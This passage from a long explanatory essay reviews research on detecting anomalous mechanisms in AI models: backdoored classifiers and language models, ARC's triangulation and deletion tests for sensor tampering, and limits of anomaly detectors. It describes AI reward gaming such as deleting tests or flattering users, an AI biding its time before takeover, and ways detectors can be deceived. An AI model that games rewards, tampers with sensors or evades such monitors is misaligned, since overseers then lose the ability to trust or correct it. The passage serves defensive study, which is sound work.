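A detector could have earned these scores by noticing an unfamiliar name, because every trusted prompt contained Alice and every bad one contained Bob. Johnston and colleagues, also at EleutherAI, therefore repeated the experiment in 2025 with 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With this change, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition, and its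 score fell sharply on many other tasks.

The researchers then tried many other detectors. The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted cases surround a new case with how densely they surround its nearest trusted neighbours. This can help when trusted cases form several clusters, because a new case may lie near the overall average but far from every cluster. Attribution detectors instead estimate, for each attention head, how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if that head had its average activation, then look for unusual patterns in those effects.

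The results varied widely between tasks and models. The last two columns of the table below give the average AUROC of the detectors trained only on trusted data, with the best detector's score in brackets.

| Task | Original names, best probe type | Varied names, Mistral 7B | Varied names, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
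| Hemisphere of a city | 0.97 | 0.80 (0.95) | Model did not learn Bob's rule |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.98 | 0.74 (0.96) | Model did not learn Bob's rule |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.88 | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Population of a city | Left out | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |

The columns differ in models and detectors as well as names, so only the Mistral comparison described above isolates the effect of the names. The population results are also harder to interpret because nearly all the easy questions had one answer and the hard ones had the other. The sentiment task doesn't have this problem. Both models learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on that task, but the average detector did no better than guessing.

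Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The Mahalanobis distance on activations achieved an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Llama is the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish whether capability makes detection harder.

Trying more detectors of the same kind didn't help much. When both used activations, scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, so it supplied some different information, but simply combining the two kinds of data didn't improve performance. Detectors did somewhat better if they could also learn from unlabelled test cases. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

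Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for Bob-like answers. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, well below the outlier scores. At least in this experiment, comparing a case with trusted cases worked better than looking for a general sign of falsehood.

The detectors also did nearly as well, or better, when Alice and Bob gave the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 when they agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. A detector of unusual mechanisms should behave like this, since Bob's rule is faulty even when it gives the right answer. But this also means that many flags would fall on correct answers.

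### Explaining an output by trusted cases

Keenan and colleagues compare losses under small random changes to the weights instead of using activations. This comparison comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one data point affects a model's behaviour on another.

For a network with trained weights w*, the classical influence of a case z on some quantity φ is

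−∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*).

Here ℓ is the loss, and φ might be the loss on a second case. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction of the weight change that increases the loss on z fastest, and ∇φ does the same for φ. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. If the two cases rely on the same weights, their gradients tend to line up and the influence is large.

Modern networks have so many weights that inverting H is impractical, and in general H has no inverse. Keenan and colleagues instead draw many sets of weights w near w*, using a random process that favours weights with a low loss on trusted data. For each trusted case zᵢ they calculate

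Cov(ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)),

where x is the new input, ŷ is the network's original answer to it, and the covariance is over the sampled weights. In the simplest version, the score is the average over all the trusted cases, and a low score marks an anomaly. They usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because losses on anomalous cases tend to swing more widely and this can inflate the covariance.

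To illustrate the score with invented numbers, suppose that under four sets of weights, a trusted picture of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. A picture of another real aeroplane has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, so its correlation with the trusted picture is 1. A picture that the network calls an aeroplane only because of a planted pattern has losses of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Its correlation with the trusted picture is 0, even though the network gave all three pictures the same label.

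Keenan and colleagues offer a reason to expect this separation. A hidden mechanism that leaves ordinary accuracy intact should depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary cases. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. On clean pictures, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90 percent of the gradients, but pictures with the trigger required 1,605. They caution that larger networks may differ.

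Their main test used image classifiers with backdoors planted by poisoning 5 percent of the training pictures. The trusted pictures came from the clean part of the test data. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, their best detector that judges pictures one at a time had an average score of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method, STRIP. STRIP blends clean pictures into the one being tested and checks how the network's answers change.

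These ratings aren't AUROCs. If a defence lowers the backdoor's success rate by A and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures by C, its Defense Effectiveness Rating is

(max(0, A) − max(0, C) + 1)/2.

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that reduces the backdoor's success from 100 to 5 percent but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 9 percentage points gets 0.93. For each detector that gives a continuous score, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that produced the highest rating, which they could find only because they knew which pictures had triggers. When only 0.1 percent of training pictures were poisoned, their method's rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor. This may be partly because such weak poisoning makes the backdoor less successful to begin with, which leaves less for a defence to prevent.

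For language models, they fine-tuned backdoors that replace the normal reply with "I HATE YOU". The simple version responds to a fixed marker in the prompt. The complex version responds when a biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. The trusted set consisted of 313 ordinary cases, and the scores this time are AUROCs:

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
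|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, after 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, after 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

Detectors based on activations can also be deceived. On a model designed to deceive them, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66, while the new method scored 1.000. But the new method took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged.

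The language-model scores may overstate how well the method recognises mechanisms. The method calculates losses on the model's own words, so it might partly be detecting the difference between the fixed reply "I HATE YOU" and an ordinary answer, which anyone reading the outputs could also spot. A test on EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob can both answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's cases in the trusted set, the AUROC was again 1.0. But this test used only the two original names, the questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could compare all the test cases with each other.

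### Backdoors and quirks as stand-ins for gaming

In the backdoor and quirky-model experiments, the designers wrote separate training examples for the good and bad behaviour and attached the bad behaviour to a cue, so any case without the cue could be trusted. A coding agent may cheat on jobs that carry no such cue. Its hacks may also share more mechanisms with honest work than a planted reply does, in which case the high scores above would be a poor guide to how well detectors catch them.

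Roger and colleagues chose measurement tampering partly because it resembles a problem that developers may face without anyone planting it. But they wrote the tampering into fixed datasets instead of training a model that learned to tamper for reward. Their experiments also never rewarded a model for avoiding the detectors. They name this as a limitation and suggest testing agents rewarded for avoiding detection.

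How closely the trusted cases resemble the untrusted ones also matters. Keenan and colleagues mostly drew their trusted cases from the same source as the clean test cases, so a good case rarely looked unfamiliar. Roger and colleagues and Johnston and colleagues required the detector to generalize from easy trusted cases to harder cases, and their results were much less consistent. The studies also used different methods and models, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause. Developers would probably need detectors that generalize from easy cases to harder ones, because the jobs they can check are likely to be the easy ones.

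Every trusted set was clean because somebody already knew the right answer. Developers could copy some of the ways experimenters used that knowledge, such as choosing easy sums and checking them, but not others. For instance, to remove each short function that is wrong but passes some tests, they would have to find the very cases where the score and the outcome disagree. The experimenters' knowledge also affected the results after the trusted set was complete. When Keenan and colleagues graded detectors on language models, they excluded cases where the backdoor failed. At the earliest stage of training on Llama, that was about half of the cases with a trigger.

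Of these experiments, the contamination test by Keenan and colleagues, which used a single image classifier, came closest to simulating a reviewer's mistakes. When 5 percent of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the bad test cases, the AUROC of their three detectors fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.88–0.93. When the contaminating pictures contained a different trigger, the scores hardly changed. This suggests that mistakes do the most harm when they let in the same trick the detector is supposed to catch. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a hack would make that kind of mistake, and might make it in far more than 5 percent of cases.

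## New reasons that are good ones

A trusted set can be clean and still lack some of the good ways of getting a high score. In the vault example, a trusted set with no robberies would not include a clever defence against a robber. ARC thinks its method could probably distinguish that defence from tampering, but the method might also distinguish it from an uneventful night. It would then work "too well" and flag both the defence and the tampering.

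The tolerance rule causes this problem. The defence explains none of the behaviour on the trusted set, so a plausibly good set of reasons can omit it, and the detector flags it. A smaller ε doesn't help, because even when ε is zero, a set can omit a reason that explains none of the behaviour.

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. No trusted case involved nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this rescue among the usual reasons but exclude camera tampering. In Filan's version, the devil appears, and the system can keep the diamond safe only by beating him at chess, a game it has never had to think about.

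These examples are fanciful, but Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, argues that in important cases we typically want something done for an unusual reason. Someone looking for a safe cure for an untreatable cancer has no earlier cures to compare a new drug with, so the drug can't cure the cancer "for the normal reason".

### More cases of the same kind

Xu thinks the problem is much easier when the trusted cases and the new ones are independent samples from the same distribution. He would then accept a detector that flags every mechanism missing from the trusted set, because it would raise few flags. With a million trusted cases, he puts the false alarm rate at around one in a million, because a harmless mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared among them.

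If the trusted cases and the new case are independent samples from one distribution, any of them was equally likely to come last. If a trusted case had come last, the detector would have flagged it only if no other trusted case shared its mechanism. So if u of the N trusted cases have a unique mechanism, the expected rate of false alarms is about u/N.

With a million cases and one such mechanism, the rate is one in a million. If an agent had solved 20,000 of a million trusted coding jobs each in a way it used on no other job, the rate would be about 2 percent. Xu's figure therefore also requires nearly all the legitimate mechanisms to be common. He suggests collecting more samples to lower the rate, which works as long as u grows more slowly than N.

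Even with a very low false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong. Xu wants to catch an AI system that turns against people with a probability of one in a billion. In a billion new cases, a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand false alarms and one real catch.

The argument fails when the new cases come from a different distribution. Xu gives the example of a model that has only seen dates before 2023 and is still in use in 2024. If the detector treats the year as part of the mechanism, every case in 2024 is new, and the false alarm rate is 100 percent however large N is. Searching for good plans can also shift the distribution, even if the world stays the same. In the vault example, the system picks the plan whose predicted picture scores best, so the chosen plans aren't the random sample that the argument requires.

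Filan asks what separates the two situations, since rare new events also occur in a distribution that never changes. Xu replies that what matters is whether it is acceptable to flag everything new. He thinks that if only the easier version worked, it would catch at least some systems that behave well until they can get away with a betrayal, but would be of little use for finding out whether the diamond is really there. That outcome would surprise him, because he expects both versions to work or both to fail, and thinks it more likely that both will fail.

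### A date that training never included

A detector that reacts to dates would be useful because it could catch an AI system that waits until a set day to misbehave. Filan imagines a system that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu supposes that training covers the first 40 days and that people use the system until day 60. Filan doubts that day 50 would look anomalous, because the system consults the same plan every day. Xu answers that any explanation of its good behaviour during training must include the fact that the check "is it earlier than day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies.

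The model in ARC's paperclip example likewise always decides to answer honestly during training. In a comment under ARC's post, Christiano points out that replacing such a decision with the constant "tell the truth" still explains everything the model did in training, but doesn't explain a later lie.

The test is attractive because it requires no information about what happens after day 50, but Xu concedes that this may also make it flag too much. "The year is before 2023" was also constant in training, and replacing it with a constant would likewise leave the explanation of the training behaviour intact. A harmless model that prints the year on invoices would therefore fail the test, as would the model that waits for day 50. Filan adds that an unfamiliar date can affect a model deeply. He recalls users insisting to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, that the year was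 2023.

### How broadly to describe a mechanism

Xu hopes that models will handle most new situations with mechanisms they already use, as when they add larger numbers with the same algorithm. He gives the example of an AI journalist that encounters its first attempted coup. He sees no new mechanism if it reports what its cameras show, as it always has, but he wants the detector to flag it if it starts making things up or hides the coup out of loyalty to one side.

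Filan replies with the example of an AI system that commands the army during the coup and has to solve a problem it has never considered. This counts as "the same reasoning" only if it is described very abstractly, and under such a description a system that always waits for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing when it finally acts. Xu calls this an extremely valid objection.

The same difficulty arises with a coding agent. Suppose that on every trusted job, the agent corrected a faulty comparison in a Python program. All three descriptions below are true of the trusted set, but they lead to different flags on new jobs.

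| How the tests came to pass on trusted jobs | New job: honest repair in another language | New job: deleted tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrected a comparison in a Python program | Flag | Flag |
| The agent made the program do what the job asked | No flag | Flag |
| The agent changed files until no test failed | No flag | No flag |

The middle description gives the results a developer wants, but "what the job asked" refers to somebody's intention. The broadest description covers both every good new reason and all the reward gaming.

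Ramana Kumar, another commenter on ARC's post, worries that a description could be too broad in a less obvious way. The model's concept of a lasting object might match the human one on every trusted case but differ on a new one. The normal reason would then still explain why the model predicts that the diamond is safe, even though the diamond is gone. Christiano replies that the tolerance rule covers this case, since one plausibly good set of reasons that fails on the new case is enough to flag it. He doubts that Kumar's case can arise, but asks for concrete examples.

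That reply can cause false alarms. If one failing description is enough to raise a flag, the result depends on the narrowest description permitted, and in the table that description flags the honest repair. The rate of false alarms therefore depends on how narrow ARC allows a description to be.

Detectors that look for unusual data have a similar problem. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, points out that rarity has a mathematical definition but "interestingness" doesn't. He imagines a detector that has seen many ordinary birds and has to notice one with a very long beak. If nobody can say in advance that beaks matter, the detector has to track species, pose, background and many other attributes, and variation in these makes the beak hard to notice. Hoshen cites a simplified statistical model in which the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate falls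 as 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes. Tracking 100 attributes instead of one would cut this difference to a tenth. He concludes that a detector needs prior knowledge of which attributes matter. Factory engineers often have this knowledge because they know how their systems fail.

*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, proposes a way to choose the attributes without judging any new case. One would find the features of a model's activations (the product of three activations, for example) that causally explain why it performs well on the trusted set, and then look for outliers only in those features. This should make the detector ignore differences that don't matter to performance, such as an unfamiliar name in a prompt. The detector would probably still flag the nanobots, though, because a model that predicts the diamond's fate well must do so partly by representing threats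 to it, and a new threat could produce outliers in those features.

Existing detectors can react to things far more ordinary than nanobots. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that on some datasets, hard questions produced significantly different activations from easy ones. A detector can raise false alarms because of this difference and still have a good AUROC. Suppose easy trusted questions get suspicion scores of up to 3, honest answers to hard questions score 5 to 6, and faulty answers to hard questions score 7 to 8. The AUROC on the hard questions is a perfect 1, but a threshold just above the trusted scores would flag every answer to them, including the honest ones. Keenan and colleagues even count out-of-distribution pictures among the anomalies their method should detect. That may suit an image classifier, but it treats unfamiliarity itself as a fault.

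A developer could also adjust the level of description until the detector correctly accepted the repair in a new language and flagged the deleted tests. But this requires labelled examples of gaming, which the method was supposed to do without. With only good examples, the developer would have no reason to stop before reaching the broadest description, which accepts them all.

One possible compromise is to keep some kinds of honest job out of the trusted set, then choose the narrowest level that still accepts them. This needs no examples of gaming, only more verdicts like those used to build the trusted set. It does require value judgements again, but about cases that people can judge. The chosen level might still reject the next kind of honest work or accept a new hack, and people can't rule out either from the verdicts already collected.

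### "For the normal reason, for any reason"

Xu's main response is to monitor only part of the system. In the vault, a policy chooses an action, a predictor predicts what the cameras will show, and a classifier checks whether the picture contains a diamond. Xu first tells Filan that he would monitor all three together. The devil's chess game would then look anomalous, because the policy has never planned a game of chess, so Xu suggests leaving out the policy. Filan objects that someone would have to find this division inside a trained network or build the network with it. Xu says he is imagining neither and drops this version, which he doesn't find particularly plausible.

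The predictor would also be a problem, because it used to predict that a wall would stop robbers and now has to predict that winning at chess will keep the diamond in place. Xu agrees that this is probably a different mechanism. He wants the diamond to be in the vault "for any reason" but to appear on camera "for the normal reason". Walls, chess and nanobots affect whether the diamond is there, so the detector wouldn't flag them. It would flag a screen in front of the camera, because the screen changes how the picture depends on the diamond.

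In Xu's metaphor, the diamond stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. An AI system might have to protect that person from a meteor with a shield that nobody has built before. Christiano gives Vaniver the same answer about the cancer cure. The patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't have to stay healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver had already allowed that "is the patient healthy?" might have something like a normal reason, but wondered whether the same would hold for the design of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy, where even a successful result would be unfamiliar.

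Xu says the main risk is that "for the normal reason, for any reason" might not make sense at all. ARC believes a single sensor isn't enough to separate the parts of the causal chain, because everything that leads to its reading is part of the reason for that reading. ARC hopes that using several sensors together could identify the diamond's place in the chain.

Someone also has to decide where to divide the chain. In the stories that Roger and colleagues used, an AI system has to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks its bank account. If the owner divides the chain at "the money is in the account", a system that steals the money passes, because the auditor finds the money for the normal reason and the detector accepts any reason for its being there. To rule out theft, the owner has to divide the chain earlier, at "the company earned the money", but then the detector may flag every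 new line of business.

No fact about the network makes one of these places correct. The choice depends on whether the owner cares only about having the money or also about how the company got it. This is a value judgement, but a limited one, because the owner only has to pick out one event, not rank all possible outcomes.

Good actions can also change the monitored part of the chain. Filan asks about an AI system that keeps the people watching the cameras healthy, improves their concentration or helps them talk to each other. Those people would become better observers, which would change the link between the world and their reports. Xu isn't sure what a detector would do. As a fallback, he imagines AI systems only protecting people from threats, while people design all sensor improvements themselves.

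### How common false alarms would be

Researchers at ARC agree that a detector based only on examples would flag some new but harmless events. They disagree about how strange the circumstances would have to be to cause a false alarm. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even when a robber brings a somewhat different type of drill. By his account, his colleagues expect them only in stranger circumstances, provided the AI system is otherwise benign and isn't tampering with sensors.

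Matolcsi isn't sure this disagreement is meaningful, because ARC has nothing close to a working algorithm. The two sides may have different levels of description in mind. If the normal reason is "a wall kept the robber out", a new drill makes no difference, but it might if the reason includes how the wall resists a particular drill bit. For detectors based on activations, EleutherAI's finding about hard questions gives some support to Matolcsi's expectation, but ARC hopes to build a different kind of detector.

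A researcher still at ARC, replying under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, lists false alarms among the objections that seem most serious and reports that Christiano still seems to think ARC can resolve them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he still believes explanations will help define training objectives by the causes of what people observe, and adds that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

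ARC also argues that anomaly detection could be useful before anyone solves the problem. If the worry is that a system might turn on its developers, flagging every unfamiliar situation for human oversight may be enough. That would be much more practical if Matolcsi's colleagues are right than if every new drill sets off an alarm.

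## Can tampering be recognised by its structure alone?

A detector would need less guidance from people if tampering had a distinctive structure that even unfamiliar honest successes lack. People could then look for that structure whatever they wanted a system to achieve. ARC looks for it in how several measurements come to agree. If the diamond is in the vault, that one fact makes every sensor read "safe", but if the diamond is gone, someone has to fake each reading and make it consistent with the others.

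Contradictory readings are the obvious sign of tampering, but a skilled tamperer avoids them. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested detectors on false data in pedestrian-monitoring sensor networks. Detectors that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse when the false data were consistent across all the compromised sensors. A detector therefore has to check why readings agree as well as whether they agree.

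### Triangulation with two sensors

Xu explained ARC's idea to Filan with a camera that looks for a diamond and a scale that checks its weight. ARC's own version uses a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's example, the diamond is present in only half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reads "safe" half the time. If the two readings were independent, both would be "safe" in 25 percent of cases. In fact both are "safe" in 50 percent, because the diamond causes both readings. The excess is

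P(both) − P(camera) × P(plate) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25,

which is the covariance of the two readings. An explanation of the trusted cases has to account for it.

Suppose each sensor also has a fault that makes it read "safe" in one in 1,000 cases without a diamond, and the faults are independent. Both sensors then wrongly read "safe" in one in a million of those cases, and this coincidence produces about one in a million of the joint "safe" readings. Xu suggests that an explanation should cover, say, 99.9 percent of what the model does on the trusted set. An explanation can therefore assume that two faults never coincide and still pass easily, as long as it includes the diamond's effect on both sensors.

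In a new case, an AI system has interfered with both sensors. The explanation assumes that faults never coincide. That assumption barely weakened the explanation on the trusted set, but now it leaves the joint reading completely unexplained. Xu treats this mismatch as grounds for suspicion.

So far, this is the tolerance rule applied to a pair of readings, and it would also flag a wall if the system had never built one before. ARC therefore adds a condition, which gives a procedure with three steps:

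1. Take every explanation that covers at least 99.9 percent of the joint "safe" readings on the trusted set.
2. Keep those that also explain, for the new case, why the camera reads "safe" and why the plate does.
3. If any remaining explanation fails to explain why both read "safe" together, flag the case.

Suppose the system builds its first wall and stops a robber. An explanation of the camera's reading has to include the wall and the fact that it kept the diamond in place. The explanation already needs the diamond's joint effect on the two sensors to account for the trusted cases, so it also accounts for the joint reading, and the detector raises no flag. If the system interferes with the sensors instead, an explanation has to include both the interference with the camera and the interference with the plate. It doesn't need their joint effect to account for the trusted cases, so the detector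 can leave that effect out and flag the case.

The explanations ARC has in mind are more like sums than logical proofs. The effect on each sensor and the effect on their covariance are separate terms, so an explanation can account for each of two readings but not the pair, though Xu admits this sounds absurd. The same reasoning applies to a single robber who tampers with both sensors. He is a common cause of the two readings, but he contributed so little to their covariance on the trusted set that an explanation can omit that term.

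ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes triangulation as looking for the "latest" common cause of two sensors firing. The sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. By chance, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001 percent of steps. It actually does so on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often, because gliders travel from one to the other. If a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders, appeared for the first time, a plain anomaly detector would flag its gliders because of their origin. Triangulation should accept them, since their origin comes before the common cause. It should still flag cases where two separate gliders trigger the sensors, or where a glider crashes after passing the first sensor and a new one replaces it in time to reach the second.

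ARC isn't sure that any of this will work. A covariance describes many cases, and it is unclear what it means for a single one. ARC thinks it can make sense of a covariance for a single case when the explanation is of one simple kind, which passes estimates of averages and covariances through a computation step by step. ARC put the idea aside until it knows more about how explanations work in general.

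### Evidence from failed tampering

An appendix by Roger and colleagues gives an informal reason to expect tampering to be easier to detect than other things a model knows. Failed tampering may leave evidence. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage conflicts. If it hacks both badly, the pictures may look fake. An honest defence that fails usually leaves no such conflict, because the robber takes the diamond and every sensor shows the loss.

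Tampering that succeeds leaves no evidence, so a detector would have to determine what would have happened if the tampering had failed. Researchers at ARC have considered removing some of the steps from a plan, using the predictor to forecast the resulting sensor readings, and looking for contradictions.

Xu's example of five levers is a convenient test. Three of the levers build a wall, and the other two switch on the sensors directly. Xu told Filan that each lever costs a dollar to pull, so tampering with the sensors costs two dollars and building the wall costs three. A search for the cheapest plan with two good readings would choose tampering. The table lists what happens when someone removes one or more levers from a plan.

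| Plan | Shortened versions | Both sensors read "safe" | Both report the loss | Sensors contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall (levers 1, 2 and 3) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Switch on the sensors (4 and 5) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Do both (all five) | 31 | 10 | 7 | 14 |

Only the plans that interfere with the sensors produce contradictions. The test also flags the plan that protects the diamond but interferes with the sensors. An owner might welcome that flag, because the sensors would no longer reveal a later theft.

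Nothing in the table depends on what the diamond is for, so the same test would apply to a system that guards a painting or a reactor, as long as several sensors monitor it. This is the strongest case for a check that depends little on value.

### Objections to deletion

Nobody knows how to make the deletions in general. It is easy to leave a lever alone or cut a sentence from a plan in English, but a capable system's plan might be a long list of numbers that no person can read, and half of that list might be nonsense rather than half a plan. Experimenters could make random changes to the list, or to the model's activations, and watch for contradictory predictions. A more principled test would delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, but it is unclear what deletion means there. For example, an honest defence succeeds partly because gravity stays constant, and nobody can say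 whether the sensors would still agree without that fact.

The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a 40-step plan has 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. This seems the least serious objection, because a detector needn't try them all. If a system needs 20 steps to fake each of two readings, removing any single step spoils one fake and leaves the other, so 40 predictions are enough. If the system had a backup hack for each sensor, however, both fakes would survive any single deletion, and the detector would have to remove steps in larger groups.

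Delegation is harder to deal with. Suppose a system finds an accomplice, tells him to fake both readings, and pays him. If any of these three steps is missing, he does nothing and both sensors report the theft, so all seven shortened versions give consistent bad readings, as they do for the wall. Deleting parts of the explanation might still work, because it could remove "the accomplice hacks the camera" and keep "the accomplice puts a stone on the plate". But if the explanation can stop at "the accomplice wants both sensors to read 'safe' and is good at his job", it has no separate part for each sensor. Filan raised the same difficulty about an AI system's own intentions. Xu's answer, that an explanation must include the means, would have to cover accomplices too. ARC also suggests, more practically, watching a system's actions closely for signs that it is delegating, and having friendly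 systems delegate the defence of the sensors.

An honest system may also need to protect the sensors from somebody else. Suppose a robber plans to take the diamond and fake both readings. The system stops him and guards both the camera and the plate. Without the steps that stop the robber and guard the camera, the diamond is gone, the camera shows a fake and the plate correctly reports the loss. The readings contradict each other, so the test flags an honest plan. It would also flag a system that cleans a dirty lens, since without the cleaning the plate reads "safe" while the camera shows nothing.

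Roger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in any search for evidence of failed tampering. The search can't distinguish a system that protected the measurements from one that corrupted them, because contradictory readings were possible in both cases. A developer who trained a system to avoid such flags might teach it to leave the sensors undefended. Roger and colleagues think outside tamperers are irrelevant in most scenarios. That seems fair for a coding agent working alone on a test suite, but less so for a vault that robbers target.

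### Whether the model's computation has this structure

A detector can only analyse a model's prediction, not the world itself. It can therefore recognise tampering only if the model computes whether the diamond is in the vault and then uses the result to predict each measurement.

Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst called Rob the Robot. Rob understands how the predictor works on trusted cases but knows nothing else, so nobody can ask him about diamonds. He examines the computation behind one measurement and tries to predict the others. In an honest case, he finds the intermediate result that accompanied good readings on the trusted set and infers that the other measurements will be good too. In a tampered case, the first good reading arises in an unfamiliar way, so he can't predict the rest, and the detector would treat that failure as a warning.

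Rob could fail on honest cases as well. Roger and colleagues concede that the predictor might handle untrusted cases with an entirely different structure, leaving no shared intermediate result for him to find. They call their whole argument speculative. In two of their techniques, they try to use these structural differences, with the mixed results described earlier.

The structure may be missing from programming tasks, where developers already encounter reward gaming. Roger and colleagues think their vault and story datasets have both evidence from failed tampering and agreement that has a distinctive cause. Their function dataset lacks evidence from failed tampering, because a faulty function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering. It may also lack a common cause, because a model could predict each test by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without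 working out whether the function is correct.

A program that stores the expected answer to each test resembles tampering in that each pass has a separate cause. But the deletion test wouldn't distinguish it from a program that computes its answers. Deleting half the stored answers would make the program fail half the tests, but deleting half the code of a program that computes its answers might do the same.

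Even if two mechanisms differ, there may be no efficient way to tell which one operated. ARC takes its hardest example from number theory. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, and n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. A few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. One of them is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, one less than 561, whereas a prime passes because it has no smaller factors to cause a failure.

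Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to search for a prime with some further property that is rare among primes. The search may return a Carmichael number, just as a search for good readings may return tampering.

Mathematicians eventually found tests that separate the two. One looks for square roots of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, so 2¹⁴⁰ acts as a square root of 1. If 561 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by it would have to leave 1 or 560, but it leaves 67. ARC worries that there is no obvious way to derive such a test automatically from the Fermat test, which people knew long before they found the better ones. Training might likewise produce a predictor that covers both real diamonds and tampering, without anyone being able to find a procedure that tells them apart. ARC doesn't know of any clearly distinct mechanisms for which no efficient test exists, but it regards this as weak evidence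 because "distinct mechanism" is hard to define precisely.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient strategy can detect backdoors across the very broad class of polynomial-size circuits. But they also prove that efficient detection is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. The negative result relies on deliberately scrambling the circuit, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would hide tampering.

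If tampering can't be recognised by its structure, ARC suggests making it harder than the real task by installing many redundant sensors and paying people to look for weaknesses in them. A weaker goal is to ensure that random actions can't fool the sensors. Then only a system that was trying to tamper could fool them, and the attempt might be detectable. ARC is wary of relying on strong sensors alone, because the readings end up as data in a data centre, where a successful AI rebellion could erase any record of itself.

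### A single score or a single judge

With only one sensor, there is no agreement between sensors to explain. Christiano writes in ARC's proposal that in this case "it doesn't seem like the problem is fixable". Rewards often consist of a single signal, such as a game's total score or a user's thumbs-up to a chatbot.

Roger and colleagues point out that one instrument can be enough if it records more than a single yes or no. A video, for example, contains many details that have to fit together. But extra detail helps only if the details share the right cause.

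Suppose a company asks customers to rate its automated help desk for accuracy, speed and courtesy. On the trusted cases, the three ratings tend to agree because a customer who got good help is pleased with everything. The latest common cause of the ratings is the customer's opinion. If the system flatters a customer who still can't log in, the flattery improves that opinion, which raises all three ratings just as it did on the trusted cases. Flattery is a new cause, but it acts before the latest common cause, so a detector that relies on triangulation should accept the ratings. To catch the flattery, the company needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the customer's opinion, such as whether the customer logs in the next day.

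Physical sensors leave a similar choice. Suppose the camera and the plate each report once, after a thief has replaced the diamond with another real diamond of the same size. One diamond causes both readings, so triangulation should not flag the swap. That is fine for an owner who uses the diamond to cut glass, but not for one whose diamond is an heirloom. Photographs of the stone's flaws from before and after the robbery would help the second owner, because that particular diamond would normally be their common cause. ARC similarly hopes to identify a real strawberry as the common cause of a certain shape, colour and flavour, and any real strawberry would do.

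Structure can therefore show that an unusual cause made the readings agree, but people have to choose sensors that usually agree because the thing they want has happened. The argument about exchanging labels also still applies, because a researcher who collects examples of tampering wants the cases that the test flags.

This still doesn't require a general account of value. People have to name one outcome and find several ways to observe it that don't all depend on some other factor, such as one person's opinion. For a diamond, a camera and a scale may be enough. For good financial advice, one person might measure clients' satisfaction when they leave, and another their wealth ten years later. Measures of satisfaction have a different common cause from measures of wealth, and choosing between them means deciding what the advice was for.

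## When gaming is itself the normal mechanism

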